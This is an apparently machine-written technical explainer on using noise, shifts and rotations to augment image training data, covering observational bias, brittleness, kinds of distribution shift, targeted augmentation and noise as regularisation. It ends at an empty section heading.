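# Data augmentation with noise, shifts and rotations against observational bias and brittleness in image models

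## What image augmentation is, and what observational bias and brittleness mean

Data augmentation means training an image model on randomly transformed copies of its training images while keeping their labels. A photograph of a cat might have some noise added on one pass, be shifted a few pixels left on the next, and be slightly rotated on the one after, but its label stays "cat". People do this for two reasons. Labelled images cost money, and transformed copies make a small collection go further. Training on the same object under many viewing conditions is also meant to keep the model's answer from depending on how somebody took the picture. Augmentation is fairly dependable for stretching a small collection. It is less consistent at reducing dependence on viewing conditions, where the result depends on how the training pictures differ from those the model will be used on later.

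### What training minimises

An image classifier is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters. It takes in a grid of pixel brightnesses and puts out a probability for each possible label. Training it requires images with known labels and a loss, which is a number for how bad a single answer is. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label: 0.105 if the model puts 0.9 on the right answer, 1.609 if it puts only 0.2 there. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over all $n$ images small:

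$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x_i$ for an image, $y_i$ for its label, $f_\theta$ for the model and $\ell$ for the loss. With augmentation, training averages over random transforms as well as over images:

$$R_{\text{aug}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(t(x_i)),\,y_i\big)\Big]$$

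The symbol $t$ is a transform such as "turn by 12 degrees", and $Q$ is the rule for drawing transforms at random. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, set out both averages and explain why training doesn't require computing the average over transforms in full, which for rotations would cover infinitely many angles. At each training step, the program picks a handful of images, draws a new transform for each, and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss on the transformed copies. Averaged over the random draws, this adjustment is the same as one computed from the full formula.

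A three-by-three image of the letter L, with brightness running from 0 to 9, is enough to see this work:

```
original    noise added    shifted left    turned 90° clockwise
0 8 0       1 7 0          8 0 0           0 0 0
0 8 0       0 9 2          8 0 0           8 8 8
0 8 8       1 8 6          8 8 0           8 0 0
```

Suppose a model gives the label L a probability of 0.9 on the original image, 0.8 on the noisy copy, 0.5 on the shifted copy and 0.2 on the rotated copy. Its loss is 0.105 on the original, but its average loss over all four versions is 0.658. A second model that gives L a probability of 0.7 on every version has a loss of 0.357 on the original and the same average loss. The first model is better under the ordinary formula, but augmentation changes the ranking, because the second model is better under the augmented formula when the four versions are equally likely.

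If the letter had moved right instead of left, its foot would have dropped out of the frame, and the remaining column of 8s would look like an I but still be labeled L. In *The geometry of invariant learning*, Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026) likewise warn that an aggressive shift can push the object out of a real image, and that some rotations turn a 6 into something close to a 9. The method therefore assumes that the transform doesn't change the true answer. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (2025) calls transforms that meet this assumption *outcome-invariant*.

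A *model* is invariant to a transformation if transforming the input leaves its output the same, $f_\theta(t(x))=f_\theta(x)$. Augmentation assumes that the true answer is invariant and trains the model towards invariance, but doesn't guarantee it. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, points out that training on rotations of up to 10 degrees may not protect against larger ones. Some tasks instead call for equivariance, where the output changes in a way that matches the change in the input. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give the example of outlining a tumour, where the outline must be rotated along with the scan.

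Averaging over transforms can also change the population of images that the model is fitting. Bouyahia and colleagues describe a new distribution, in which an image is drawn from the original source and a randomly drawn transform is applied to it. If the original images appear equally often at every angle, rotating them leaves the distribution unchanged, and the benefit is like that of a larger sample. Chen and colleagues prove that in that case averaging over the transforms reduces variance, meaning how much the result depends on which images happened to be in the collection. They also trained a small standard network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, with and without random crops and mirror flips, repeating each run 15 times. Augmentation raised accuracy, most of all when they used only half the training data. If every training object is in the middle of the frame,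 however, random shifts produce images that the original source did not contain. This is useful for correcting a bias, but it also means the model is partly fitted to images that may never occur in use.

Image augmentation is older than deep learning. Chen and colleagues trace it back at least to Baird, who in 1992 built a generator that degraded images according to a set of parameters. In the mid-1990s, researchers working on handwritten digits slanted, stretched and shifted their examples to get more of them, and elastic distortions followed in 2003. AlexNet, the network that in 2012 made deep learning the standard approach to ImageNet (more than a million labelled photographs in a thousand classes), relied on random crops and flips, and most of its successors kept them. In 2018, AutoAugment used an automatic search to choose the transforms, and a year later RandAugment reduced that search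 so that it needed little compute.

### Observational bias

Observational bias is a systematic pattern in images that comes from how, where or with what instrument they were taken, rather than from the object shown. In astronomy, a galaxy's angle and apparent size in an image depend on where Earth is, so Tohill, Bamford and Conselice (2022), in *Exploring the Morphologies of High Redshift Galaxies with Machine Learning*, call orientation, size and position observational biases. In a hospital, the bias may come from the scanner, because two machines can record the same patient with different amounts of noise unrelated to the disease.

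Photographers usually put their subject in the middle of the picture, and the makers of MNIST did the same with its handwritten digits. *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* (2021) notes that every MNIST image has a completely black margin. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) measured centring in ImageNet from the boxes that annotators had drawn around the objects. They found that most classes are strongly centred, that objects hardly ever sit in a corner, and that objects fill about half of the picture on average.

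*Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models of the CLIP family, which match pictures with captions, on photographs of a small object near a table or chair. The models had to identify what each picture showed, and the right answer named both things. All 17 did worse when the small object was off-centre. OpenAI's larger CLIP model fell from 94.2% to 76.7%, and one openly trained model fell from 65.7% to 10.5%. Object size and surroundings also varied in those photographs, so Chew and colleagues pasted objects of fixed size onto textured backgrounds, and the gap remained. They trace the loss to the step where the network combines all its image patches into one summary, because the patches still contained information about the missing object. They did not retrain any models, so photographers' habits are only a plausible explanation for the gap.

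Standard augmentation does not reliably remove such a bias. Fatima and colleagues pasted ImageNet objects onto unrelated backgrounds and compared a baseline ResNet-50, a common image network, with one trained on heavier augmentation. For objects about a third as wide as the picture, the baseline got 28.4% right in the centre and 27.4% in the corner, a gap of one percentage point. The heavily augmented network got 33.3% and 20.0%, a gap of about 13 points, although it was more accurate than the baseline on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

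A domain is one source of images, such as a camera, a hospital, a telescope or a survey. Much observational bias is constant within a domain. This makes it hard to notice, because a model that relies on the bias will still score well on test images from the same domain.

Systematic errors in labels are also called bias, but they need different treatment, because a rotated copy of a mislabelled image keeps the wrong label. *Mitigating Bias in Deep Learning* (Medina-Rosales, Cabrera-Vives and Miller, 2023) describes volunteers who sorted blurry galaxy pictures and called many disk galaxies "smooth" because the blur had hidden the disk. The bias score is near zero when the mix of labels among otherwise similar galaxies does not vary with image resolution. The volunteers' labels scored 0.370, and a network trained on them scored 0.378.

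The collection itself can also be lopsided. In an example from Castro and colleagues, doctors send a skin lesion for biopsy only if it looks suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy-confirmed labels is short of plainly harmless lesions, and no transform of the images brings the missing patients back. (The border is not perfectly sharp. Throwing out noisy scans at quality control is a choice about what to collect, yet its effect resembles a change of scanner.)

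### Brittleness

A model is brittle when a small change in the image that leaves the correct answer unchanged causes a large change in its output. Image networks can be brittle to shifts, though for years many people assumed they were not, because they were trained on random crops and apply the same filters at every position. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) shifted 1,000 ImageNet pictures by a single pixel. The top label changed up to 30% of the time when the pictures were shrunk well below the usual size and set on a black background, and about 10% of the time near the usual size. They applied the same shift to every picture rather than searching for a damaging one, as someone attacking a model would.

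Azulay and Weiss's most useful finding links brittleness to observational bias. A one-pixel shift hardly ever changed the networks' predictions on pictures that closely resembled the training set, but it changed almost 30% of them on pictures unlike anything in it. They call this partial invariance, because the networks had become invariant to shifts only for the kind of picture photographers take.

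The usual measure today is the flip rate. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, define it over the set $P$ of all pairs of an original image $x$ and a changed copy $x'$, where $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer:

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(x,x')\in P}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(x')\neq\hat{y}(x)\big]$$

They also count the share of images that flip at least once, which can be much higher than the flip rate. If ten images are each shifted in four directions and three of the forty copies flip, each from a different image, the flip rate is 7.5%, but 30% of the images flip at least once. Wani and colleagues measured flip rates of 6.2% for shifts and 12.2% for rotations on Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about pictures. About 17% of images flipped under at least one shift.

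Most of these changes don't show up in accuracy scores. Among the answers that changed after a shift, 694 went from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right, so the score would fall by only 76 answers. Larger models have this problem too. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports how often slight changes of exposure flipped models' answers to a set of multi-step science questions. The flip rate was 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, more than twice the 9.6% for GPT-5.5, although their accuracies were close, at 91.8% and 93.2%. The benchmark involves a search for variants that flip the answer, so these rates are not the chance that one random change of exposure would do so.

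### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use. Write $p$ for the training data and $q$ for the data in use. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives compact definitions of three kinds:

- The images change: $q(x)\neq p(x)$ while $q(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)$. This is covariate shift. The example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) is a model trained on daytime pictures and put to work at night.
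- The class frequencies change: $q(y)\neq p(y)$ while $q(x\mid y)=p(x\mid y)$. This is prior probability shift, or prevalence shift in medicine. The disease looks the same but more people have it.
- The relation between image and label changes: $q(y\mid x)\neq p(y\mid x)$ while $q(x)=p(x)$. This is concept shift. Two hospitals grade the same scan on different scales.

A label-preserving transform can imitate only a change in the images. If we take 100 scans of sick patients and 900 of healthy ones, and add three rotated copies of each, we have 400 and 3,600, so 10% of the scans still come from sick patients. Castro and colleagues make the general point that such augmentation adds no information about how frequent the classes are. Class frequency strongly affects how often a model's alarms are correct. If a model catches 80% of the sick and raises a false alarm on 10% of the healthy, 47% of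 its alarms are correct when one patient in ten is ill, and 77% when three in ten are. Augmentation doesn't help against concept shift either, since every copy carries the old label, and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) concludes that standard transfer learning and domain adaptation cannot guarantee a fix for it.

A change in disease frequency and a new scanner can look much the same from a model's outputs alone, and mistaking one for the other can do harm. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) explain in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that a light recalibration of the outputs can often repair a change in disease frequency, but may badly degrade the model if the real cause was a new scanner.

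Augmentation can imitate only some changes in the images. Random noise may resemble the effect of an older scanner, but no shift or rotation resembles the effect of an older group of patients, whose brains differ in size and appearance. Changes of instrument also do not fit neatly into one definition, because they can alter both the images and the relation between image and label. If a new telescope blurs more, for example, a smooth-looking smudge is more often a disk galaxy than it used to be. Castro and colleagues put such changes in a separate category, acquisition shift, which covers changes in how an image records its subject.

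This determines the order of work. The first step is to establish how the domains differ and whether any transform that keeps the label resembles that difference. If none does, no augmentation setting will help. The second step is to choose noise that resembles the instrument's, and shifts and rotations whose ranges and borders leave the object intact. Galaxy images are a good example of these choices being made together. The third is to set the augmentation strength while checking each class separately, because average performance can rise while one class gets worse. The fourth is to test under conditions that the training transforms did not include. The last is to ask whether the shift is gone or just harder to detect.

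## Deciding whether augmentation can correct a given bias

Before choosing a transform, it pays to write down every known way in which the domains differ. For tissue slides from several hospitals, the list might include the colour of the stain, the make of the scanner, how advanced the patients' cancers are, and how many slides contain a tumour at all. Augmentation can deal with stain colour and perhaps with the scanner. Randomising how advanced the cancers look would throw away evidence, and no transform changes how many slides contain a tumour. Three questions sort such a list:

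1. Does the difference carry information about the label in the places where people will use the model?
2. Can a transform randomise it?
3. Does the image still deserve its label afterwards?

Augmentation suits a difference only if the answers are no, yes and yes.

### Auditing the differences

The audit is worth doing only if differences between domains lower the model's accuracy, because images from a new place may simply be harder to classify. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) checked this in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* for BirdCalls, a set of bird recordings turned into images of pitch against time. They trained one model on clips from the original microphones and another on some of the clips from three new microphones, then tested both on the remaining new clips. The first got 44.6% right and the second 84.4%, so the new clips were not especially hard. The check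 required a few hundred labelled clips from the new microphones.

The question about label information is the easiest to get wrong. Features that vary between domains can help predict the label, but people tend to assume they are all nuisances. In iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from fixed cameras, each camera has nearly the same background in every picture. The exact number of trees in that background doesn't help identify animals at another camera, but knowing whether the habitat is dry savanna or rainforest does, since wild African elephants don't live in Guatemala. The animals are often blurred or half hidden, and then the habitat may be the best clue. The answer also depends on the intended use, because habitat would be a bad guide for a model that sorts zoo photographs.

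The third question must be answered separately for each task. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) gives the example of random colour changes, which are harmless for many objects but change the correct answer for a traffic light. Random cropping can also remove the part of the image that justified the label.

| Difference between domains | Informative about the label? | Can a transform randomise it? | Is the label still true? | Decision |
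|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stain colour of tissue slides | No | Yes, by varying the dyes | Yes | Augment |
| Stage of the patients' cancers | Yes | Only by distorting the cells | Doubtful | Leave alone |
| Trees and stones behind an animal | No | Yes, by pasting the animal elsewhere | Yes | Augment |
| Habitat behind an animal | Yes | Yes, by pasting the animal elsewhere | Yes | Leave alone |
| Share of patients with the disease | Yes | No | Not applicable | Recalibrate the outputs |
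| Overall look of a scanner's images | Usually not | Only in part, for example its noise level | Needs checking | Try generated images, or collect more |

Habitat is the row to watch. A transform can randomise it and every label stays true, yet doing so makes the model worse.

### Four kinds of feature

Gao and colleagues turn the label question into a model. They treat an image as the product of four groups of features, sorted by whether they vary with the label and whether they vary with the domain:

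| | Related to the label | Unrelated to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Same across domains | Object: the animal's shape | Noise: the way the animal faces |
| Varies across domains | Informative domain feature: the habitat | Spurious domain feature: the number of trees |

The formulas below write $x_{\text{obj}}$ for the object features and $x_{\text{noise}}$ for the noise. The informative domain features are $x_{\text{d:robust}}$, and the spurious ones are $x_{\text{d:spu}}$. Both features in the right-hand column are nuisance features, meaning that they carry no information about the correct label in the population of interest. ("Noise" here covers any irrelevant variation within a domain, and has little to do with grainy pixels.)

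The table describes the whole population of domains, and a training set contains only a few of them. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides with three training hospitals, the task is to predict whether a small patch contains a tumour. Stain colour is unrelated to tumours in general, but within those three hospitals tumour and healthy patches happen to differ in average colour, so a model can gain accuracy from a simple colour threshold. A shortcut is a cue like this one, which the model uses and which predicts the label in the collected data but not in general.

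Gao and colleagues then define three kinds of augmentation by what they replace with random values:

- Generic augmentation, a standard transform chosen without regard to how the domains differ, replaces only $x_{\text{noise}}$. A mirror flip is an example.
- Targeted augmentation replaces $x_{\text{d:spu}}$ and keeps $x_{\text{d:robust}}$.
- Domain-invariant augmentation replaces both, so that nothing in the image gives the domain away.

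Domain-invariant augmentation carries a risk, because a model can become invariant by discarding information it needs. Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts*, show this with points that have three coordinates. The third coordinate records only the environment, and the first two are equal in normal points. A summary that keeps just the first coordinate is invariant to the environment, but it gives the normal point (1, 1, 1) and the anomaly (1, 2, 1) the same value. A summary that keeps the first two coordinates is also invariant, and it distinguishes the two points.

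### Why more images per domain do not help

To compare the three kinds, Gao and colleagues analyse a linear regression. Each domain $d$ has hidden averages $\mu^{(d)}_{\text{robust}}$ and $\mu^{(d)}_{\text{spu}}$, drawn at random with variance $\tau^2$. The features of a single image scatter around its domain's averages with variance $\sigma^2$. The label depends on the object and on the informative average:

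$$y=\beta_{\text{obj}}^\top x_{\text{obj}}+\beta_{\text{robust}}^\top\mu^{(d)}_{\text{robust}}+\varepsilon$$

With unlimited images from each of $D$ training domains, ordinary least squares gives the domain features the weights

$$\hat\theta=(\sigma^2 I+M)^{-1}M\beta,\qquad M=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\mu^{(d)}\mu^{(d)\top}$$

where $\beta$ holds the true weights, which are zero for spurious features.

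Suppose a regression is trained on data from two hospitals, with one informative feature whose true weight is 1 and one spurious feature. Both features average $+1$ in one hospital and $-1$ in the other, and $\sigma^2=0.1$. The two features are indistinguishable in these data, so the regression gives each a weight of 0.476. At a third hospital, the informative feature averages $+1$ and the spurious one $-1$. This hospital's true contribution to the label is 1, but the model predicts $0.476-0.476=0$.

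Generic augmentation leaves that prediction at 0. It alters only $x_{\text{noise}}$, which appears nowhere in $M$, so the regression weights stay the same. Adding a million slides from the same two hospitals wouldn't help either, because it would make the estimates of their averages more precise without adding a hospital where the features disagree. Targeted augmentation scrambles the spurious feature, so that feature's weight falls to 0, the informative feature's weight rises to 0.909, and the prediction at the third hospital is 0.909. The prediction is below 1 because individual images vary around their hospital's average. Domain-invariant augmentation gives both features a weight of 0 and again predicts 0.

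The theorems generalise this to many features. They concern excess risk, which is the expected squared error on new domains minus that of the best linear model for the whole population. Let $\gamma^2=\tau^2/\sigma^2$, let $p_{\text{robust}}$ be the number of informative domain features, and let $p_{\text{dom}}$ be the number of all domain features. In units of $\tau^2\lVert\beta_{\text{robust}}\rVert^2$:

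$$\text{none or generic}\;\ge\;\frac{\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}\Big(1-\frac{D}{p_{\text{dom}}}\Big)\quad\text{for } D<p_{\text{dom}}$$

$$\text{targeted}\;\le\;\frac{\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}\Big(\frac{1}{D}+\frac{2(p_{\text{robust}}+2)\ln(4Dp_{\text{robust}})}{D(1+\gamma^2 r)^2}\Big)$$

$$\text{domain-invariant}\;=\;\frac{\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}$$

In the bound for targeted augmentation, $r$ is any number between 0 and 1 for which $D>2(p_{\text{robust}}+2)\ln(4Dp_{\text{robust}})/(1-r)^2$.

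Gao and colleagues ran simulations with $\gamma^2=10$, 5 informative features and 500 spurious ones. With 200 training domains, the numbers come out as follows:

- With no augmentation or generic augmentation, the excess risk is at least $0.909\times(1-200/505)=0.55$. The 200 domains can span at most 200 of the 505 directions in which domains vary. In the other 305 the training data contain nothing to learn from.
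- With targeted augmentation and $r=0.2$, which requires at least 180 domains, it is at most $0.909\times(0.005+0.0645)=0.063$.
- With domain-invariant augmentation it is 0.91, however many domains there are.

For scale, even the best linear model has an error of 0.09 in these units, on top of the random error in the labels.

Generic augmentation helps when images are scarce. In simulations with 100,000 training examples, it was no better than no augmentation, as the theory predicts. With 5,000, the unaugmented model could memorise individual examples by their noise features. Generic augmentation prevented this, but its error stayed well above that of targeted augmentation until there were about 1,000 domains. With 5,000 examples and few domains, domain-invariant augmentation beat both generic augmentation and no augmentation, a better result than the theorem suggests.

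The linear model assumes that the transform changes all the spurious features and none of the informative ones. It also assumes that new domains come from the same population as the training domains, and a new generation of scanners violates this assumption. The bound for targeted augmentation requires at least 29 training domains with one informative feature and at least 108 with five. Camelyon17 has three training hospitals and BirdCalls has nine training microphones, so for these datasets the theory can explain a benefit but not guarantee one, and the evidence for targeted augmentation has to come from experiments.

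### What happened on real images

For Camelyon17, Gao and colleagues used Stain Color Jitter, a transform that pathology researchers had developed earlier. It converts each pixel into amounts of dye, multiplies and shifts those amounts at random, and converts them back, leaving the shapes of the cells unchanged. At a strength of 0.05, a dye amount of 0.50 becomes a value between 0.425 and 0.575.

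For iWildCam, they cut out the animal and pasted it onto an empty picture from another camera that had recorded the same species. This changes the trees but roughly preserves the habitat. For BirdCalls, they pasted calls onto background sound from the same region and varied the colours of the resulting image to imitate different microphone settings.

The table gives results on hospitals, cameras and microphones that were not in the training data. Macro F1 combines the share of a model's identifications that are right with the share of the animals it finds, and averages over species so that rare species count as much as common ones.

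| Training | Camelyon17, accuracy | iWildCam, macro F1 | BirdCalls, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 65.2% | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Best competing method | 75.3% | 33.3% | 31.8% |
| Pasting without regard to habitat | Not applicable | 34.7% | 33.7% |
| Targeted augmentation | 90.5% | 36.5% | 37.8% |

RandAugment, a generic method, was the best competitor on both photographic sets. Its ten-point gain on Camelyon17 is larger than the theory allows with unlimited images. Gao and colleagues attribute such gains to limited data. RandAugment's usual transforms also include colour changes, so it may have randomised some of the stain colour by accident. Other generic methods lowered accuracy. For example, CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another, reduced it to 60.9% on Camelyon17.

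Gao and colleagues also pasted onto backgrounds from any camera or region, which destroys the habitat cue and so tests the effect of wrongly treating habitat as irrelevant to the label. This scored 1.8 points lower on iWildCam and 4.1 points lower on BirdCalls than pasting that respected habitat, but it still beat every competing method. Randomising too little was worse, as varying only the colours scored 26.1% on BirdCalls, no better than no augmentation.

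The gains were much smaller when Gao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a large pretrained model, by continuing its training on the new task. Targeted augmentation raised its score from 96.0% to 97.1% on Camelyon17 and from 43.5% to 45.5% on iWildCam. Even without augmentation, CLIP did better on both datasets than the smaller networks did with it. Anyone starting from a strong pretrained model can therefore expect a gain of a point or two, and might first check whether a better starting model helps more.

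### Augmentation as a simulated intervention

*Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2020) describes the same problem in terms of causes. Its example is a model that tells cows from camels. The country where someone takes a picture influences both the animal and the landscape, so the landscape predicts the animal. A direct remedy would be to move cows into the desert and photograph them there. This would be an intervention, which means setting a variable by hand so that its usual causes no longer affect it. Moving the cows is impractical, but randomly changing the colours of the landscape in existing pictures may be a fair substitute.

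Ilse and colleagues state when it is. Let $h_d$ be the features caused by the domain, $h_y$ those caused by the label, and $f_X$ the process that turns them into a picture. The transform must satisfy

$$\text{aug}\big(f_X(h_d,h_y)\big)=f_X\big(\text{do}(h_d),h_y\big)$$

where "do" marks an intervention. Changing the finished picture must give the same result as changing the landscape before taking it.

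Rotated handwritten digits meet this condition almost exactly. Ilse and colleagues created four domains by rotating digits 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, then trained on three and tested on the fourth. Random rotation raised average accuracy from 85.7% to 95.9%. The gain was largest when the upright digits were held out, with accuracy rising from 75.4% to 96.1%.

They also propose a way to choose transforms. For each candidate, they train a classifier to predict the domain from transformed pictures, and they keep the candidate on which the classifier is least accurate. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, this procedure picked four colour and brightness changes, which raised accuracy from 67.1% to 74.9%. Applying all the candidate transforms at once gave 58.8% on PACS and 70.5% on the rotated digits, both lower than with no transforms.

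A transform can hurt performance even when it preserves the label. Random rotation alone lowered performance on PACS considerably. An upside-down dog is still a dog, but dogs are usually upright, and the model had been using that to classify them.

The domain classifier can't distinguish a spurious domain feature from an informative one. On iWildCam, using it to choose augmentations would probably lead to pasting animals onto any background, since that best hides which camera took the image. Ilse and colleagues assume that the whole link between domain and label may break in new domains, whereas Gao and colleagues assume that part of it, such as the link between habitat and species, will last. Gao and colleagues' assumption is the better one for cameras in the wild, but discarding habitat is safer if a model must also cope with animals in unfamiliar places. The classifier is useful for drawing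 up a shortlist of augmentations, but someone who knows the subject has to decide which domain features are informative about the label.

Ilse and colleagues concede that there is usually no way to verify that a transform changes all of the domain features $h_d$ and none of the label features $h_y$. In a synthetic test with five features of each kind, adding noise to all five domain features worked as well as removing them. Adding noise to three or more domain features still worked better than no augmentation, in some cases even when the noise also corrupted some label features.

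*An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, a more recent theoretical paper, supports the same conclusion. It treats a label-preserving transform as a "soft" intervention, which changes how images arise without setting their features to fixed values. Such a transform can reduce the bias from a hidden common cause if it varies the spurious features, though the true causal effect may remain impossible to determine. Rotating a tissue slide, for instance, preserves its label but leaves the stain colour unchanged, so it can't reduce bias from that colour.

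### Building the transform

Qu and Xie (2024), in *Connect Later*, give a recipe for designing a targeted augmentation when unlabelled data from the new domain are available:

1. Find a measurable feature on which the domains differ.
2. Estimate how that feature is distributed in the new domain.
3. Write a transform that remakes an example as if the feature had another value.
4. For each training example, draw a new value and apply the transform.

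Their clearest example uses measurements of brightness over time rather than pictures. Astronomers can label exploding stars and similar objects only when they are near and bright, but want to classify distant ones too. The feature is redshift, the stretching of light that increases with distance. For an object at redshift 0.5, the recipe draws a new value between 0.475 and 1.25, then stretches the times and wavelengths and adjusts the brightness to match. Accuracy on the full survey rose from 61.3% to 67.5%, while accuracy on the near objects fell from 71.6% to 68.8%. Pretraining on unlabelled data without the transform gave 67.8% on the full survey, and combining pretraining with the transform gave 79.9%.

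On Camelyon17, pretraining alone reached 91.4%, slightly more than the 90.5% from targeted augmentation, and combining them reached 94.9%. On iWildCam, pretraining alone raised performance only from 30.4% to 31.2%, and most of the improvement came from targeted augmentation. To explain the difference, Qu and Xie measured how often a classifier confuses pairs of groups. A useful transform should make pictures of the same species from different cameras easy to confuse, and keep pictures that differ in both species and camera easy to tell apart. Unlike the domain classifier, this check takes the label into account.

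Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *D-GAP*, report that the ratio of those two confusion rates on iWildCam was 0.33 without augmentation, 1.72 with RandAugment and 4.03 with pasting. They also try to do without a hand-made transform. Their method splits an image into waves of different frequencies and mixes the strength of each wave with that of the same wave in an unlabelled image from the new domain, most heavily at the frequencies to which the model is most sensitive. If a wave has strength 10 in the training image and 4 in the new one, a mixing weight of 0.2 gives 8.8 and a weight of 0.8 gives 5.2. The method then blends in some of the new image's pixels to restore detail.

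D-GAP reached 96.4% on Camelyon17 and 36.8% on iWildCam, where Qu and Xie got 36.9% from pretraining and pasting. On galaxy pictures from a different telescope, it raised accuracy from 54.3% to 83.4%. But a model may be sensitive to a frequency because that frequency carries real evidence. Wang and colleagues tested whether the sensitive frequencies follow the domain or the class, and found that they follow the domain only slightly more. On the galaxy pictures, the overlap was 0.58 between different classes in one domain and 0.55 for one class across domains. Automatic mixing can also sharply reduce accuracy. On Camelyon17, blending pixels alone cut it from 91.4% to 69.8%. Users of D-GAP don't have to design a transform, but they still need labelled images from a held-out domain to find out whether the method has erased something useful.

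Some differences, such as the overall look of a scanner's images, are too complicated for a hand-written formula. Researchers working on medical images have recently trained generators to produce counterfactuals, which show how the same patient's scan would have looked under other conditions. *Pixel-level Counterfactual Contrastive Learning for Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) describes a generator for chest X-rays that takes sex, scanner type and the presence of fluid around the lungs as separate inputs, so it can change the scanner type without changing the disease. According to the review *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, training with such images made models more robust to changes of scanner than standard methods did, especially for scanners with few examples.

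Most of these generators learn from scratch on the target domain, so they need many images from it. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) instead adapts large pretrained image generators, including to domains with different equipment.

A generator can change more than its user intended. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026), which uses generated images to test classifiers, warns that changing a patient's recorded sex may also change anatomy, image acquisition or shortcut cues associated with it. The same could happen with scanners. If one scanner is in a ward for very ill patients, a generator may learn signs of illness as part of that scanner's appearance, and its images would then fail the audit's third question.

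## Adding noise: kind, strength and side effects

A scanner's noise level can be imitated without a trained generator. A program draws a random number for every pixel and adds it to the pixel's brightness. The numbers usually come from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero, and their standard deviation, written $\sigma$, sets the strength of the noise. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ changes about two thirds of the pixels by less than 0.1. How much noise to add, and what side effects it has, depend on how noise affects a model during training, which is simple to describe when the noise is small.

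### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that adding a little noise to the inputs has almost the same effect as training on clean inputs with an extra loss term that penalises large changes in the model's output for small changes in its input.

Take a model $f$ that puts out a single number, an image $x$ with correct answer $y$, and the squared loss $(f(x)-y)^2$. Add noise $\varepsilon$ that is independent from pixel to pixel, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its slopes and curvatures there, gives the output on the noisy image:

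$$f(x+\varepsilon)\approx f(x)+\sum_i \varepsilon_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

Now subtract $y$, square, and average over the noise. Any term with a single $\varepsilon_i$ averages to zero, and so does the product of two different pixels' noise, while $\varepsilon_i^2$ averages to $\sigma^2$. Ignoring terms of order $\sigma^4$, this leaves

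$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+\varepsilon)-y)^2\big]\approx (f(x)-y)^2+\sigma^2\sum_i\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2+\sigma^2\,(f(x)-y)\sum_i\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}$$

The last term is awkward because it can be negative, but Bishop's main result is that it drops out. With plenty of data and a flexible enough model, training on clean images drives $f(x)$ to the average correct answer for $x$, and a little noise shifts it from that average only by order $\sigma^2$. Averaged over the labels, $f(x)-y$ is therefore also of order $\sigma^2$, which makes the last term of order $\sigma^4$. This leaves the clean loss plus $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2$, the noise variance times the squared length of the list of slopes.

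For a linear model, $f(x)=w^\top x+b$, the slopes are the weights and the curvatures are zero, so the result is exact at any noise strength. The penalty is $\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2$. With weights 3 and 4 and $\sigma=0.1$, it is $0.01\times(9+16)=0.25$. Statisticians call training with this penalty ridge regression, which is closely related to weight decay in deep learning.

Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness, and the task needs a total weight of 7 on them. Putting all the weight on one pixel gives a penalty of $0.01\times 49=0.49$, while putting 3.5 on each gives 0.245. Noise therefore favours models that average over neighbouring pixels. This averaging blurs fine detail, which causes the main side effect of noise training.

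Classifiers usually train on the logarithmic loss instead, and Bishop covers that case as well. For two classes, where the model turns a score $a(x)$ into a probability $f$ with the usual S-shaped function, the penalty works out at

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,f(1-f)\,\lVert\nabla a(x)\rVert^2$$

The factor $f(1-f)$ is 0.25 when the model gives a class a probability of 0.5, and 0.0099 when that probability is 0.99. So the penalty falls mainly on images near the boundary between classes.

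### Where the approximation ends

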